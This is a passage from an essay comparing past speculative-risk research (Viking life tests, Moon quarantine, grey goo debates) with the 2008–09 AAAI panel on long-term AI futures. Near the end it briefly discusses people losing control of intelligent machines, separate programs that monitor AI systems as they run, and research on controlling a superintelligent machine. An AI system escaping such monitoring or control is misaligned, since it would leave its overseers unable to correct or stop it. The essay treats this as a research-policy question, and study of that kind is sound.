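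Nobody has found life elsewhere since, so Simpson's complaint is still accurate, but the field has produced a good deal of knowledge. The review *Exobiology* (1964) lists three ways to look for life on other planets. Researchers can study how life might have begun on Earth, find out whether conditions on other planets rule out life, or search those planets for organisms. The first two teach people about the Earth and the planets even if there is no life elsewhere. NASA's exobiology programme also helped pay for the kind of research into life on Earth that Simpson had wanted to fund. It supported the biologist Carl Woese, who showed in 1977 that some microbes that look like bacteria belong to a separate branch of life, now called the archaea.

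Looking for organisms directly was less successful. In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of life. One experiment gave the result its designers had expected from living things, but another instrument found no clear evidence of the organic matter that living things are made of. Most scientists concluded that unusual chemistry in the soil had caused the positive result. They had known too little about that chemistry to design a test that could settle the question, and NASA didn't land on Mars again until 1997. Some of the effort would have been better spent studying the soil first, which is a point in favour of establishing the basics before asking exciting questions.

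NASA quarantined the first astronauts who returned from the Moon for about three weeks, in case they had brought back dangerous microbes, and dropped this precaution in 1971. There were no microbes, so the quarantine achieved nothing. It was still a reasonable decision, because nobody had examined the Moon's soil before and an epidemic would have been far worse than three weeks of isolation.

### Molecular nanotechnology

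The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of molecular assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He also warned that self-copying assemblers might escape and consume every living thing, turning the world into what people came to call "grey goo". Researchers and campaigners were soon discussing the dangers and benefits of a machine that nobody knew how to build.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that nobody would ever build a molecular assembler. He said it would need fingers to move atoms, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit where the reaction took place. And the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right positions and let them combine. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from genetic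 instructions, as proof that molecular machines can build things precisely.

In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make steel or computer chips. If Drexler's assemblers worked like ribosomes, they would have the same limits, and if they didn't, ribosomes were no evidence for them. This reply is strong, and the argument from the human brain to strong AI has the same weakness. Smalley was less convincing when he treated the lack of a known chemical method as proof that none could exist. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

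*Against nanoethics*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, reports that Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to assess whether molecular manufacturing was really possible. The US Congress had already asked for a similar study, which the National Research Council published in 2006. The council said that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast such systems could work or how many errors they would make, and sensibly recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. So an official attempt to settle feasibility first ended without an answer.

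In spring 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. Far more of it was about nanoparticles, which companies were already making, and it recommended that factories and laboratories treat them as hazardous until people knew more. The grey goo scare may have helped start an inquiry into a real problem, although the government might well have ordered one anyway.

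The debate also improved the speculation. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so grey goo was unlikely to happen unless someone designed it on purpose. This is useful to know if anyone ever builds an assembler, but nobody has. The work that now looks most wasteful assumed that assemblers would exist and discussed their social effects. Nordmann mentions a group that wanted people to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganize their economies in case molecular manufacturing arrived within twenty to fifty years, but almost twenty years later no economy has needed to do so.

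### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Computer scientists faced a similar choice when AAAI, the field's main American association, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel discussed the subject for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had drawn up safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent machines on a large scale.

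The panel nevertheless recommended research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. Chalmers published his definitions and premises the following year. The panel also looked at nearer-term problems, and warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study people and attack computer systems. As far as Horvitz and Selman knew, nobody had done this, but they wanted research on defences to begin before anybody did. This was good advice, because attackers now use AI in this way.

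The panel was less careful about what to tell the public. It suggested explaining that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning people's attention to shorter-term challenges, even though it had just heard that research was needed to find out how likely those outcomes were. A more consistent message would have been that most members doubted such outcomes and that nobody had studied the question properly.

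In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency, but that about five years afterwards many AI researchers thought progress was speeding up dramatically. The main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, had made this possible with the help of far more data and computing power.

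Selman also explained why AI researchers couldn't simply copy the biologists of 1975. Genetic engineering experiments posed an immediate risk, which the biologists could reduce by physically containing the experiments. A technique with many uses, such as face recognition, is much harder to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitor them as they run. This approach continued the verification research that the panel had recommended while its members still doubted the danger.

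### What the useful work had in common

Woese's research on microbes, the advice on nanoparticles and the methods for verifying software were useful even if there were no aliens, assemblers or superintelligent machines. The plans for an economy of abundance, however, depended on assemblers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and that preference makes sense for research too. For example, a study of how quickly clerks find new work after a program replaces them would be useful even if strong AI were impossible.

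This would be too strict as a general rule. The Moon quarantine was useful only if the Moon had microbes, and research on controlling a superintelligent machine may be useful only if somebody builds one. Such work has to pass the threshold test, and its supporters should expect to stop if somebody rules the possibility out. NASA could drop its quarantine because scientists had examined the astronauts and rocks and found nothing alive.
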